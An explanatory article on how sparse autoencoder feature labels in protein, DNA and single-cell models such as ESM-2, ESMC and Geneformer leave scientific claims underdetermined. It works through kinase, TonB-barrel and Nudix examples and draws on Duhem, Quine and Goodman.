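# How sparse autoencoder feature labels underdetermine scientific claims, and how to narrow them before testing

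## What a sparse autoencoder feature is and how it gets its label

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger neural network as a sum of a few active features from a dictionary of thousands. Each feature has an activation at every position of the input, a non-negative number that measures how strongly the feature is present there. After training, features are identified only by number, so researchers attach a short label to each one, such as "binds kinase active site" or "tumor marker".

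Biologists have begun to use these labels to decide what to investigate. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, used the features of a protein model to generate hypotheses about biological mechanisms, including unknown ones. A label is only a few words long, but a testable hypothesis has to state which inputs it covers, which quantity changes, by how much and under what conditions, so many hypotheses can fit the same label. The number depends on what information was used to write the label.

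### The models underneath

A biological foundation model is a large neural network that learns from raw biological data, usually by predicting parts of the data from other parts. ESM-2, a protein language model, learns from protein sequences, which are chains of amino acids (called "residues") written as letters. Its training hides about 15% of the residues at random, and the model predicts them from the rest (*Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, 2026). Evo 2 does something similar for DNA. It trained on 9 trillion base pairs and can take in a million at once (*Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, 2026). Geneformer learns from the gene activity of about 30 million single cells, and scGPT from about 33 million. Other models learn from microscope images of tissue.

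Such a model represents each position of its input as a vector, a list of numbers that every layer updates. The smallest ESM-2 uses 320 numbers per residue. The vector encodes whatever the model has learned about zinc-binding sites, but no single number in it represents zinc binding. The usual explanation is superposition, meaning that the model represents more concepts than it has numbers, so each number helps represent many concepts. An SAE spreads the same information over more numbers. MIT's *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models* describes an expansion from 480 neurons to about 20,000 nodes, with a constraint that keeps most nodes at zero.

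### From a vector to a few active features

The encoder of an SAE turns the model's vector x into a list of activations z:

z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

Here b is an offset that centres the vector, W has one row of weights per feature, and c holds one constant per feature, which often works as a threshold. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector from the activations:

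x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

Each dᵢ is feature i's direction in the model's space. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² small. With this objective alone, the SAE could use every feature a little on every input, so the classic method adds a sparsity penalty, λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ), which increases with each feature's activation. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) used this method to expand the 320 numbers of the smallest ESM-2 into 10,240 features per layer.

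In a toy example, x = (4, 5) and b = (1, 1), so x − b = (3, 4), and the dictionary has three features. The rows of W, which are also the decoder directions, are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and c = (−4, −5, 0). Multiplying x − b by W gives (3, 4, 5), adding c gives (−1, −1, 5), and ReLU leaves z = (0, 0, 5). The decoder returns (1, 1) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4, 5), which reconstructs x exactly from one active feature. The first two features could also reconstruct x, with activations of 3 and 4, but the penalty would be 7λ instead of 5λ, which pushes training towards the single feature.

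Many newer SAEs replace the penalty with a TopK rule, which keeps the k largest scores at each position and sets the rest to zero. In the toy case with c = 0 and k = 1, the scores are 3, 4 and 5, so only the 5 is kept. If the input is x = (4, 1) instead, the scores are 3, 0 and 1.8, so the first feature stays active and the third feature's 1.8 is set to zero. Under TopK, a feature may therefore have an activation of zero only because other features scored higher at that position, so a zero doesn't prove that the property is absent.

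The size of the dictionary also affects how broad a feature is. Biohub's *ESMC SAE Overview*, the guide to a family of SAEs for the protein model ESMC, gives the example of a small dictionary in which one feature fires on all metal-binding sites. A larger dictionary may instead have separate features for zinc fingers, iron-sulfur clusters and calcium-binding loops. A feature's breadth therefore depends partly on the dictionary size an engineer chose before training, which the label doesn't record.

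### Precision, sensitivity, specificity and F1

At each position, most labelling methods compare whether the feature fires with whether the concept is present. Suppose a protein dataset has 10,000 residues, of which 100 lie in binding sites, and a feature fires on 120 residues.

| | Residue in a binding site | Residue elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 80 | 40 |
| Feature silent | 20 | 9,860 |

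Precision is the share of firings that fall on true cases, here 80/120 = 0.67. Sensitivity, which machine-learning papers call recall, is the share of true cases on which the feature fires, 80/100 = 0.80. Specificity is the share of non-cases on which it stays silent, 9,860/9,900 = 0.996. F1 combines the first two:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity) = 0.73

F1 is low whenever precision or recall is low. It ignores the 9,860 residues where the feature correctly did not fire, which is useful when the concept is rare. A useless feature that fired at random on 1% of residues would still have a specificity of 0.99. Precision depends on how common the concept is in the test data. If the test data had equal numbers of binding-site and other residues, the precision of the same feature in the table would rise above 0.99.

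### Matching features to a database

The most common source of labels for protein features is Swiss-Prot, the human-curated part of the UniProt protein database. Simon and Zou took 50,000 Swiss-Prot proteins and used the curators' notes to mark each residue yes or no for 433 concepts, such as active sites, zinc fingers and disulfide bonds. They then converted each feature's activations into yes-or-no marks at five cut-offs, computed F1 for every feature-concept pair, and kept the cut-off with the best score for each pair. A pair counted as a match if its F1 exceeded 0.5 on each half of the proteins separately.

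This procedure matched up to 2,548 features per layer, compared with at most 46 of the model's own neurons. SAEs trained on a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights produced features for individual amino acid types but none for the biological concepts, which is good evidence that the matches reflect something the model learned.

Feature 7653 fires on two conserved positions in the tyrosine recombinases, a family of DNA-cutting enzymes whose characteristic domain is hundreds of residues long. Its sensitivity is only 0.011 when counted by residue. Simon and Zou therefore counted sensitivity by domain, so that one hit anywhere in a domain is enough, and this raised it to 1.0. The adjustment is reasonable because the feature picks out every such domain in the test set, but it also means that a feature for two particular residues can get the same label and the same perfect score as a feature for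 the whole domain.

The score depends only on the curators' marks and whether the feature fired, not on how far its activation exceeded the cut-off or how the model then uses the feature. Properties that no curator recorded cannot become labels. When the database is missing a mark, a correct firing counts as an error. For example, Simon and Zou found that feature 939, which detects a motif called the Nudix box, fired strongly on one protein that had no matching mark in Swiss-Prot. Another database, InterPro, confirmed that the protein has the motif.

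Labels also cover only a modest share of features. *RumiFold* (2026), a study of a language model that folds proteins, includes a 16,384-feature SAE trained on representations from ESM-C (also written ESMC). Its Swiss-Prot rule used more than 9,000 concepts and labelled 21.3% of the features. Most of the labelled features detect a protein family or domain and fire on only a few residues of each member.

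### Testing a feature's top genes for enrichment

In a single-cell model, the positions are genes, and the natural reference is a catalogue of gene sets, such as the genes in a pathway or those involved in cell division. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, labelled features of Geneformer and scGPT this way. For each feature, he listed the 20 genes with the highest mean activation, then used Fisher's exact test to calculate the probability that 20 randomly drawn genes would overlap a given set at least as much. If a pathway contains 200 of 20,000 genes, a random draw includes 0.2 of them on average, and the probability of drawing five or more is roughly one in a million. Because he tested against many sets from five databases, he also applied a correction that holds the expected share of false findings to 5%.

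One feature had CDK1, CDC20, DLGAP5 and PBK among its top genes, which are all active in dividing cells, and received the label "Cell cycle (G2/M)". Of the 82,525 Geneformer features, 52.4% matched at least one gene set, as did 31.0% of the 24,527 scGPT features.

The Geneformer features with at least one match had nearly eight on average, for a total of 336,067. Gene sets overlap, so the same 20 genes can match sets for mitosis, chromosome segregation and a particular signalling pathway, and the short name in a table of examples is chosen from those matches. The test also discards the order of the 20 genes, the strength of their activations and every gene ranked below them, so a feature that responds to a few genes can have the same top 20 as one that responds weakly to hundreds.

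### Starting from the concept

Contrastive feature search runs in the other direction. The researcher picks a concept that the model has probably learned and looks for features that are more active where the concept is present. Mukherjee, in a blog post about the use of the method on Evo 2, works through the case of coding DNA, the stretches that spell out proteins:

1. Run the model and its SAE over a stretch of about 100,000 base pairs, which yields one list of 32,768 activations per base.
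2. Average the lists over all coding positions, and separately over all non-coding positions.
3. Subtract the second average from the first.
4. Keep the ten or so features with the largest difference.

The subtraction removes features that are strong everywhere. If the DNA comes from the bacterium *E. coli*, a feature for bacterial DNA may have the highest average in coding regions, but its average is about as high outside them, so the difference is near zero. *G4SAINT enables interpretable prediction of RNA G-quadruplex binding proteins* describes the same technique for proteins, comparing residues inside and outside annotated RNA-binding domains.

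A difference of averages is a crude measure because a feature with an activation of 40 on 2% of coding positions and zero on the rest has the same average there as one with an activation of 0.8 on all of them. For that reason the Evo 2 team also checked its candidates by F1 score, and Arc Institute's *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer* ranks features by how well they classify known genomic concepts.

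The choice of contrast is the deeper limit. Coding DNA differs from non-coding DNA in several ways, and Mukherjee mentions two: a higher content of the bases G and C, and a pattern that repeats every three bases. The search would return a feature that tracked only GC content as a candidate for "coding region". The search also involves only one concept, so a feature keeps its label even if it responds equally well to a concept nobody entered.

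### Descriptions from language models

The remaining method produces the labels that read most like scientific claims. Researchers show a language model the passages on which a feature fires most and ask it what they have in common. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* introduced the method in 2023, and Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* applied it to SAE features later that year. It works well for text. If the passages all mention the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, the answer is obvious. Nobody can read a stretch of amino acids this way, as Mukherjee points out, so biological versions of the method supply annotations along with the sequences.

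Simon and Zou did this for 1,200 features. For each feature, they chose proteins across the whole range of peak activation, with extra examples from the top of the range and ten random proteins on which the feature was inactive. They gave the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet a table listing each protein's Swiss-Prot information, its peak activation and the residues where the feature was active, and asked for a description and a one-sentence summary. Including weak and inactive examples improves on the original method, because a description based only on the top examples may fit only the strongest activations.

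But the description still relies on Swiss-Prot. Agreement between a language model and a database match on a label is weaker evidence than it looks, because both depend on the same curators' notes. The method also never removes one property from a protein to test whether the feature still fires. The language model receives only proteins that exist in the database, with all their correlated properties.

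### Detection scoring

A fluent description may be wrong, so researchers usually check whether it predicts when the feature fires on new inputs. In detection scoring, a second language model, the judge, receives the description and a shuffled batch of inputs, only some of which make the feature fire. The judge marks the inputs on which it predicts firing, and the score is the accuracy or F1 of those marks. Here, firing is the truth and the judge's marks are the guesses, which reverses the roles in the table above.

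An older variant, simulation scoring, compares a predicted activation at each position with the real value. Simon and Zou used a coarser form, in which Claude predicted the peak activation of each new protein from the description and the protein's annotations. The median correlation with the true values was 0.72, so for a typical feature the predictions accounted for about half of the variation between proteins. Because this test covers whole proteins, a description that named the right family but the wrong residues could score equally well.

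Detection scores have a similar weakness because the silent inputs are chosen at random. Suppose a feature fires only on Nudix enzymes, but its description is the much wider class of "magnesium-dependent enzymes that act on phosphates". The judge sees 50 inputs on which the feature fires and 50 random silent ones. If two of the silent proteins belong to the wider class, the judge makes two mistakes and scores 98%, while the correct description would score 100%. The two descriptions are practically indistinguishable with a batch of that size, although they give different predictions for every non-Nudix enzyme in the wider class.

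### Sixteen thousand labels at once

These methods can now label every feature in an SAE's dictionary. In May 2026, the research institute Biohub released the protein model ESMC and a map of 6.8 billion proteins (Axios, *Zuckerberg's Biohub unveils AI "world model" of proteins*, 2026). The main SAE for the largest version of ESMC has 16,384 features, of which 64 are active on each residue. A system of language-model agents described all 16,384. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents used GPT-5 and assigned 3,096 features to structural motifs, 2,984 to ligand-binding sites, 2,254 to domains, 1,938 to membrane association, 1,431 to disorder, 1,189 to catalytic function, and smaller numbers to eight other categories.

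Describing every feature is convenient, but it removes a useful signal. A database match can fail, as it did for nearly four in five features in *RumiFold*, whereas here every feature has a description, whether its pattern is sharp or muddled. The notes to Biohub's table, *ESMC SAE Features*, warn that the descriptions are not necessarily comprehensive and may miss nuances of features with complex meaning or little activity in Swiss-Prot, the database the agents worked from. For each feature, the table also gives an activation threshold above which the description is reliable.

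Feature 2 is one of the 2,984 features labelled as ligand-binding sites. Its description covers flexible loops, rich in glycine and acidic residues, that sit at the mouths of active sites, act as lids and hold negatively charged molecules, often with the help of magnesium. The feature is active in 9.6 million of the 208 million proteins in UniRef90, a far larger collection than Swiss-Prot. Glycine content, acidity, flexibility, position at the mouth of a cleft and ligand binding tend to occur together in natural proteins, and the labelling procedure does not separate them.

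## How one label fits many quantitative hypotheses

A protein kinase is an enzyme that transfers a phosphate group from ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells, to another protein. Its catalytic domain has about 250 residues, which fold into two lobes with an ATP molecule in the cleft between them. Beside the cleft lies the catalytic loop, where most kinases have the residues histidine, arginine and aspartate in a row. Human cells make about 500 kinases from several subfamilies, and many cancer drugs work by blocking their active sites.

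A feature labelled "binds kinase active site" could respond to almost any of this. The wording is odd, since a feature is a number inside a network and can't bind anything. A reading is one precise hypothesis that the label allows. The table lists seven readings, each with a measurement for which it predicts a different result from the others.

| Reading: the feature fires… | Measurement | Result if the reading is right | Result under the other readings |
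|---|---|---|---|
| on the catalytic-loop histidine | Activation at the loop after swapping the histidine for a tyrosine | Falls to zero | Little change |
| on any ATP pocket | Activation on HSP90, which binds ATP but is not a kinase | Fires | Silent |
| on the whole kinase fold | Share of the domain's 250 or so residues on which the feature fires | Nearly all | A small part, or a graded pattern |
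| on one subfamily, say tyrosine kinases | Sensitivity on tyrosine kinases and on serine/threonine kinases, separately | High on the former, near zero on the latter | Similar on both |
| in proportion to conservation | Correlation between activation and conservation across the domain, leaving out the active site | Strong | Near zero |
| in proportion to binding affinity | Activation across mutants of one kinase with known affinities for ATP | Rises with affinity | No steady relation |
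| on proteins that block kinases | Activation on PKI, a small protein that sits in the active site of protein kinase A | Fires | Silent |

The PKI reading is the most literal, because PKI binds a kinase active site, but hardly anyone writing the label would mean it. The readings about the histidine, the pocket, the fold and the subfamily concern where the feature fires. Those about conservation and affinity concern how strongly it fires, and a yes-or-no score discards that information. Readings can also combine. For example, a feature could fire only on tyrosine kinases, with a strength proportional to conservation.

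None of the rows includes an effect size yet. "Rises with affinity" could describe a feature whose activation doubles when binding becomes ten times tighter, or one whose activation rises by 2% for the same change. An experimenter would need far more mutants to detect the smaller increase.

Suppose a lab tests the label on 100 tyrosine kinases and 100 proteins that bind no ATP, and the feature fires on all of the kinases and none of the other proteins. Despite this perfect score, the experiment rules out only one of the seven readings, PKI, because the other six all predict the same result.

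### Kinase features in practice

Several of these readings resemble published features. Hu and colleagues looked for the ESMC features that best separate enzyme classes. For transferases, the class that includes kinases, the top feature was 10312, described as a phosphate-binding loop "common to kinases and NTP-binding proteins" (NTPs are ATP and its chemical relatives). This is nearly the ATP-pocket reading. The loop has the pattern GXXXXGK followed by T or S, where X is any residue. Adenylate kinase, which moves phosphate between small molecules, has this loop, but protein kinases bind ATP with a different one. Proteins with several unrelated folds carry out the kinase reaction, so a biologist who took "kinase" to mean "protein kinase" would test the wrong proteins. Although 10312 was the top feature for transferases, its mutual information with the class is only 0.022, so knowing whether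 it is active removes less than 5% of the uncertainty about whether an enzyme is a transferase.

In ESM-2, Simon and Zou found a cluster of kinase features with similar decoder directions and examined three of them. One fires on the helix and strand just before the catalytic loop, and the other two fire on separate regions near the loop. The proteins that activate any one of the three most strongly also activate the other two, with activations above 0.8 on a scale where 1 is a feature's maximum. A test that records only the peak activation per protein would not distinguish the three features, but comparing the positions where they fire does. Simon and Zou drew all three on protein kinase A, which has a tyrosine where most kinases have the catalytic-loop histidine. If a feature fired at that position, that would be enough to reject the hypothesis that it detects the histidine.

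*Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* (2026) supports reading a label as a graded claim about function. The study matched features to annotations such as "kinase domain" and "ATP binding site", then looked at mutations that change a single residue. Mutant proteins lost more function in laboratory assays when the mutation pushed a matched feature below its normal activation at more positions. In five kinase assays, these drops in activation were concentrated in subdomain IX, which supports the catalytic loop from behind but contains neither the loop nor the ATP pocket. A biologist who took "active site" literally would therefore have looked in a different part of the domain.

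The conservation reading also has a counterpart in Hou, Liu and Shen's *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* (2025). They trained an SAE with an extra penalty that encourages nearby residues to have similar activations, then compared its features with 177 experiments in which biologists had mutated a protein residue by residue and measured the damage. When they chose the best of 40,960 features for each experiment, the median rank correlation between activation and a residue's importance was 0.41, but choosing the best feature each time inflates that figure. Feature 8824 alone had a median correlation of 0.36 across the experiments, which is better evidence that some activations track importance, if only loosely.

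### Three barrels with the same label

TonB-dependent receptors sit in the outer membrane of bacteria and import scarce nutrients such as iron compounds. Like many other membrane proteins, each contains a beta barrel, a sheet of strands rolled into a tube. Three neighbouring features in Simon and Zou's SAE are labelled "TonB-dependent receptor beta barrel", with F1 scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. Only the first is specific to this family. The other two fire on beta barrels in general. They received the same label because TonB barrels are among those they fire on and both scores exceeded the 0.5 cut-off.

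You can calculate precision from an F1 score and the recall. With a recall of 1, precision equals F1 / (2 − F1), which gives 0.996, 0.66 and 0.44 for the three features. A precision of 0.44 means that more than half of the feature's firings are outside the family named in its label.

A score of 0.611 could also come from a feature with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.44, which would never fire outside the family but would miss more than half of it. The label should be broader if the feature detects barrels in general, and narrower if it detects only some TonB receptors. F1 weights precision and recall equally, so readers cannot tell which correction is needed from a table that lists only labels and F1 scores.

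### What a change of unit does to the score

Feature 7653, which fires on two positions in each tyrosine recombinase, has perfect precision on the 45 recombinases in the test set. Its recall of 0.011 by residue gives

F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.011 / (1 + 0.011) = 0.022

Counted by domain, the feature's recall is 1.0 and its F1 is 1, although the firings are the same as in the residue count. Two hits per domain at a residue recall of 0.011 imply a domain of roughly 180 residues, so the feature fires on 90 of about 8,200 domain residues. It therefore passes the domain count, which tests whether it fires somewhere in every domain, but badly fails the residue count, which tests whether it fires throughout the domain. Without the domain adjustment, the feature would have had no recombinase label.

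The adjusted score mixes two units, because precision is still measured per residue and recall per domain. If feature 7653 also fired on 90 stray residues in other proteins, its precision would fall to 0.5 and its F1 to 0.67. A feature that fired on all 8,200 domain residues and the same 90 strays would have a precision and F1 of 0.99. The same number of mistakes therefore lowers the score far more for a feature that fires on few residues.

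Any feature whose label names a site could be a family detector of this kind. In the SAE that *RumiFold* reports for ESM-C, 37 of 179 domain, repeat and motif concepts had a dedicated feature, compared with 17 of 141 binding-site concepts and 7 of 69 active-site concepts. When a feature in an SAE like this fires near an active site, a family detector that happens to use those residues is a serious alternative to an active-site detector.

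### Backbone shape separates features that share a label

*Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* offers a systematic way to find differences between SAE features that share a label. The method describes the 21-residue window around each residue with 44 numbers. Most of them measure the shape of the protein's backbone, such as its curvature, twist and contacts, and a few record the rough amino-acid composition. For each feature, a classifier learns to predict from these numbers where the feature fires, and it yields a list of how much each number contributed. Two features with the same label from the InterPro database count as distinguishable if the cosine similarity of their lists is below 0.5.

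By this measure, geometry distinguished 59% of label-sharing features at layer 2 of the small ESM-2, 78% at layer 4 and 69% at layer 6. One example uses the human protein Q15120, which is another trap for the word "kinase". It is an enzyme that phosphorylates pyruvate dehydrogenase, but its ATP pocket resembles that of HSP90 and its fold is unrelated to that of protein kinase A. Four features have the label "Histidine kinase/HSP90-like ATPase domain", and on this protein:

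- 6775 fires on the first and last thirds of a helix-rich region;
- 5508 fires on the middle third of the same region;
- 9608 fires on the segments that connect this region to the next helix-rich one;
- 8254 fires on that next region.

On the proteins they share, the features did not overlap at all in 80.6% of comparisons.

The percentages for whole layers deserve more caution than this example. When a classifier predicts poorly, its list of contributions is partly noise, and at layer 4 about 82% of the geometrically annotated features scored below 0.3 on a scale where guessing scores about 0.01 and perfect prediction scores 1. The classifiers for the four features above all scored over 0.65. The shapes also come mostly from AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts protein structures, so using them to interpret another network trained on protein sequences is somewhat circular, though the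 researchers did check a small set of experimentally determined structures. These problems don't weaken the observation that the four features fire in different places, which is visible without a classifier.

### Counting how many features share a label

In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) measured how often labels repeat across 722 features from two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. Researchers had labelled these features by hand for the Sparse Feature Circuits project, using only 235 distinct labels. The most common label, "plural nouns", was attached to 101 features, and 82% of the features shared their label with at least one other.

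To express this as one number, McCann used conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about which feature F someone has in mind after hearing its label A:

H(F | A) = Σ (nₐ / N) log₂ nₐ

N is the number of features, nₐ is the number with label a, and the sum runs over all labels. If every feature had its own label, each logarithm would be zero, leaving no uncertainty. If every label covered exactly two features, the result would be 1 bit, or one yes-or-no question. Identifying one of 722 features without its label takes log₂ 722 = 9.50 bits. Knowing the label removes 6.65 of those bits on average and leaves 2.85, which is like choosing among 2^2.85 ≈ 7 equally likely features. The label "Plural nouns" contributes (101/722) × log₂ 101 = 0.93 bits, about a third of the remaining 2.85.

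The exact figure shouldn't be carried over to biology. The corpus is small, and it comes from a project that studied how models make verbs agree with their subjects, which explains why so many labels mention plurals. McCann also pooled two models, 18 layers and four kinds of model component. A reader normally knows which model and layer a feature belongs to, which alone would separate many of the 101. Some repetition may also be harmless, if a model carries the same concept through several layers. Matching labels as exact strings, however, undercounts repetition, because it treats "plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases) as different labels although they mean nearly the same thing.

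The annotators' notes are more informative than the entropy. For features that share the label "plural nouns", annotators wrote notes such as "algebra contexts" and "multiple languages", or noted that the feature predicts words like "are" and "were". For 39 of the 70 features with notes, the notes included hedges such as "mostly" or "except". Anyone who copies only the label column loses these details. McCann proposes a score that rewards a label for separating its feature from similar ones.

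The formula also applies to protein features, where very short labels score poorly. Identifying one of ESMC's 16,384 features takes 14 bits. Someone who knows only that a feature is in the category "ligand-binding site" still has 2,984 candidates, and identifying the right one takes another 11.5 bits. The full descriptions are much more specific, but tables and figure captions often give only the short label.

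### Three gaps between a label and a discovery

The examples so far mix three different kinds of slack, which need different evidence to remove.

A label may fit several features, or fit its own feature badly, as in the barrel and plural-noun examples. Hou and colleagues compared their features with a database of short functional motifs. They counted a match when a feature separated motif residues from the rest with an AUROC above 0.9. (AUROC is the probability that a random residue inside the motif has a higher activation than a random residue outside.) Of the 114 motifs with a match, 67 matched more than one feature.

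Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe a less visible fault in *DECODE*, incoherent splitting, in which two features divide one concept along an arbitrary line. Their example is a pair of features that fire on different mathematical terms for no discernible reason. Each feature looks clean in isolation, so checking one at a time misses the problem. If two features split the kinases in this way, a biologist could spend months looking for a difference between two groups of enzymes when the split is only an accident of how the SAE trained. Comparing the firings of neighbouring features takes little work by comparison, because it needs only the model and a set of sequences.

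A complete record of where a feature fires on natural proteins can still fit several interpretations, because the relevant properties occur together. Nearly every tyrosine kinase has the histidine, the ATP pocket and the fold. Hou and colleagues' feature 27416 matches 17 different motifs, all at the C-terminus, the end of the protein chain. Each motif would suggest a different function for the feature. Across 25 motifs found only at the C-terminus, the feature's median AUROC is 0.97, but it has no predictive power for motifs elsewhere.

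The feature is active in 96% of proteins with a known C-terminal motif but in only 39% of random proteins, so the data don't support the idea that it simply marks the end of the chain, regardless of function. It more likely tracks some property that functional tails have more often than other tails, but the 17 motif names don't help identify that property. More natural proteins of the same kind wouldn't help much either. Telling the candidate properties apart requires inputs in which they don't vary together, or a measurement of how activation changes as one of them varies.

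Even a reading that correctly describes the feature is a claim about a neural network, and it may not hold for real proteins. ESM-2's training data contain no measured affinities. If a feature's activation rose with ATP affinity across natural kinases, the model might have learned a pattern that evolution left in the sequences, and that pattern could fail for an engineered mutant.

Kendiukhov tested for this gap in single-cell models, using experiments in which biologists had turned down one gene at a time in human cells. If Geneformer's features encoded regulation, turning down a transcription factor (a protein that switches other genes on or off) should have specifically changed the features tied to its known target genes. This happened for 3 of 48 factors. Training the SAE on cells from several tissues raised the count only to 5. Many of the gene-set labels are probably accurate about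 which genes the model groups together, but readers can easily take a label such as "MAPK/TGFβ signaling" as a causal claim, and genes that are active together need not control one another.

Sometimes a feature correctly fires where the database lacks an annotation, as with the missing Nudix mark. Simon and Zou also describe a feature for bacterial glycosyltransferases, enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. Most of the proteins on which it fires have no recorded binding sites. One protein does, and its sites for a sugar-carrying molecule and for magnesium are next to the residues where the feature fires. Simon and Zou therefore propose sites at the corresponding positions in the other proteins. The proposal assumes that the feature marks the same thing in every protein, that it marks proximity to the binding site and not just membership in the family, and that the unexamined enzymes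 bind there. They note that the proposed sites still need validation, which a higher F1 score for the feature would not provide.

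## Why a claim that fits many outcomes is hard to refute

Suppose a biologist mutates one of the binding sites that Simon and Zou proposed for bacterial glycosyltransferases and finds that the enzyme still binds its sugar as well as before. The label may be wrong, but perhaps the mutation was too mild, or a neighbouring residue compensated for it, or the feature marks a slightly different place in this enzyme. She can't count the result against the label until she decides how far to trust her other assumptions.

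### Hypotheses are tested in groups

Early in the twentieth century, the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *Physical Theory and Experiment* that no experiment in physics can refute a hypothesis in isolation. One of his examples is Newton's theory that light consists of fast particles. Combined with assumptions about how water and air attract the particles, the theory implies that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault measured the speeds and found the opposite. Something in Newton's system was therefore false, but it could have been an assumption about attraction rather than the claim that light consists of particles. Duhem thought physicists could have built a particle theory that agreed with Foucault's result if they had wanted to.

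The psychologist Paul Meehl (1978), in *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks*, wrote the argument as a formula:

(T and A and C) → O

A theory predicts an observation only in combination with auxiliary assumptions and assumptions about the experimental conditions. If the observation doesn't occur, we can conclude only that the theory or at least one of those assumptions is false.

Duhem thought the logic of testing was simpler in physiology than in physics because physiologists reason directly about what they see, although he conceded that a physiologist who reads a thermometer relies on physics. Work on SAE features is more like physics as he described it, because even the statement "the feature fired on a kinase" depends on a trained SAE, a cut-off and a list of kinases.

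In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, W. V. O. Quine (1951) extended the argument to all knowledge. He held that we can keep any statement "come what may" if we change enough of our other beliefs, even if that means dismissing an observation as a hallucination. Larry Laudan replied that keeping a belief may be logically possible but unreasonable (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*). Duhem's own claim was weaker. Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, argues that Duhem never held that every hypothesis can be saved. Duhem left the decision whether to abandon a hypothesis to scientists' "good sense", and noted that Jean-Baptiste Biot, who had defended the particle theory for years, gave it up after Foucault's measurement although logic didn't force him to.

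### Feature 939 and the missing Nudix annotation

Feature 939 in Simon and Zou's SAE fires on a single conserved residue in the Nudix box. In Meehl's notation, T is the claim that the feature fires strongly only in Nudix boxes, and A is the assumption that Swiss-Prot marks every Nudix box. Together they imply that the feature fires strongly only on proteins with a marked Nudix box. But it also fires strongly on the protein B2GFH1, which has no such mark, so at least one of T and A is wrong.

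Simon and Zou concluded that B2GFH1 was missing an annotation in the database. They had some reason to think so before they consulted another database, because every other protein with high activation had the annotation, and the sequence around the point where the feature fired in B2GFH1 closely resembles the annotated motifs. But the first reason relies on the feature's own record, and the second on how the sequence looks. The better evidence is that InterPro lists a Nudix motif in the protein.

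Under a rule Duhem took from the physiologist Claude Bernard, an experimenter may not attribute an unexpected result to a secondary cause unless a special experiment has given evidence of that cause. The InterPro entry meets this standard because it doesn't depend on feature 939's activations and could have shown no motif. Few proteins contain a Nudix box, so a coincidental match would be unlikely.

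InterPro confirms that B2GFH1 contains a Nudix motif, but not that the motif is at the residue where the feature fires. InterPro and ESM-2 both work from sequence, so a stretch that only looks like a Nudix box could cause errors in both, and neither shows that the protein works as a Nudix enzyme. Simon and Zou made a similar check for feature 436, which fires on about 80 residues of the peptidase S1 domain, and again InterPro confirmed only that the unmarked protein contains the domain. Single cases also don't show how many unmarked firings are gaps in the database. To estimate that, a researcher could look up every unmarked protein on which feature 939 fires strongly, and an equal number on which it does not fire, then compare how often InterPro finds the motif in each group.

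Without such a check, the same move can protect any label. Someone who wanted to keep the label "TonB-dependent receptor beta barrel" on the broadest of the three features that share it could claim that every firing outside that family reflects a missing annotation. The feature's precision would rise from 0.44 to 1 without any new measurements, and no future firing could lower it, because "TonB receptor" would then mean "whatever this feature fires on".

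Duhem discusses a similar argument by the philosopher Édouard Le Roy, who held that no experiment could contradict the law that a freely falling body accelerates at a constant rate. If the acceleration varied, Le Roy would conclude that the body wasn't falling freely. Duhem agreed that physicists would first look for an obstacle such as air resistance, but he thought they were entitled to do so only because the theory had succeeded so often, not because the law was true by definition. Meehl later proposed similarly, in a paper summarised in *Appraising and Amending Theories* (2025), that a theory is worth rescuing if it has already made precise and unexpected predictions that came true.

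A good record doesn't guarantee that the rescue will work. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers blamed an unseen planet, calculated its position and found Neptune in 1846. They tried the same explanation for Mercury, but the planet they proposed, Vulcan, doesn't exist, and Einstein's general theory of relativity later explained the anomaly. Both proposals were legitimate because astronomers knew where to look and could find out if they were wrong. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper allowed scientists to change an auxiliary assumption if they aimed at new predictions that could fail. The claim that the database is missing a Nudix mark passes this test, but the claim that the database must be incomplete somewhere is too vague to pass.

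### Rival explanations of the same firings

The difficulty described so far arises when a prediction fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it holist underdetermination and distinguishes it from contrastive underdetermination, in which several hypotheses fit the evidence even though no prediction has failed. For example, if you know only that someone spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each, you can rule out six oranges, but you can't tell whether they bought one orange and eight apples or two oranges and six apples.

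Duhem also recognised that even if Foucault had ruled out the particle theory for good, he would not have proved the rival theory that light is a wave in a mechanical medium. James Clerk Maxwell showed that light could instead be an electrical disturbance.

Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* shows that the same past cases can support incompatible generalizations. Goodman calls a thing "grue" if it is green and first examined before a certain time t, or blue and not examined before t. Every emerald examined before t is both green and grue, so it supports both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". These claims make incompatible predictions about emeralds first examined after t, but examining more emeralds before t doesn't help us choose between them, since each new one fits both.

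If a researcher has tested a feature only on kinases from Swiss-Prot, the results fit both the label "fires on kinases" and the narrower label "fires on kinases from well-studied organisms".

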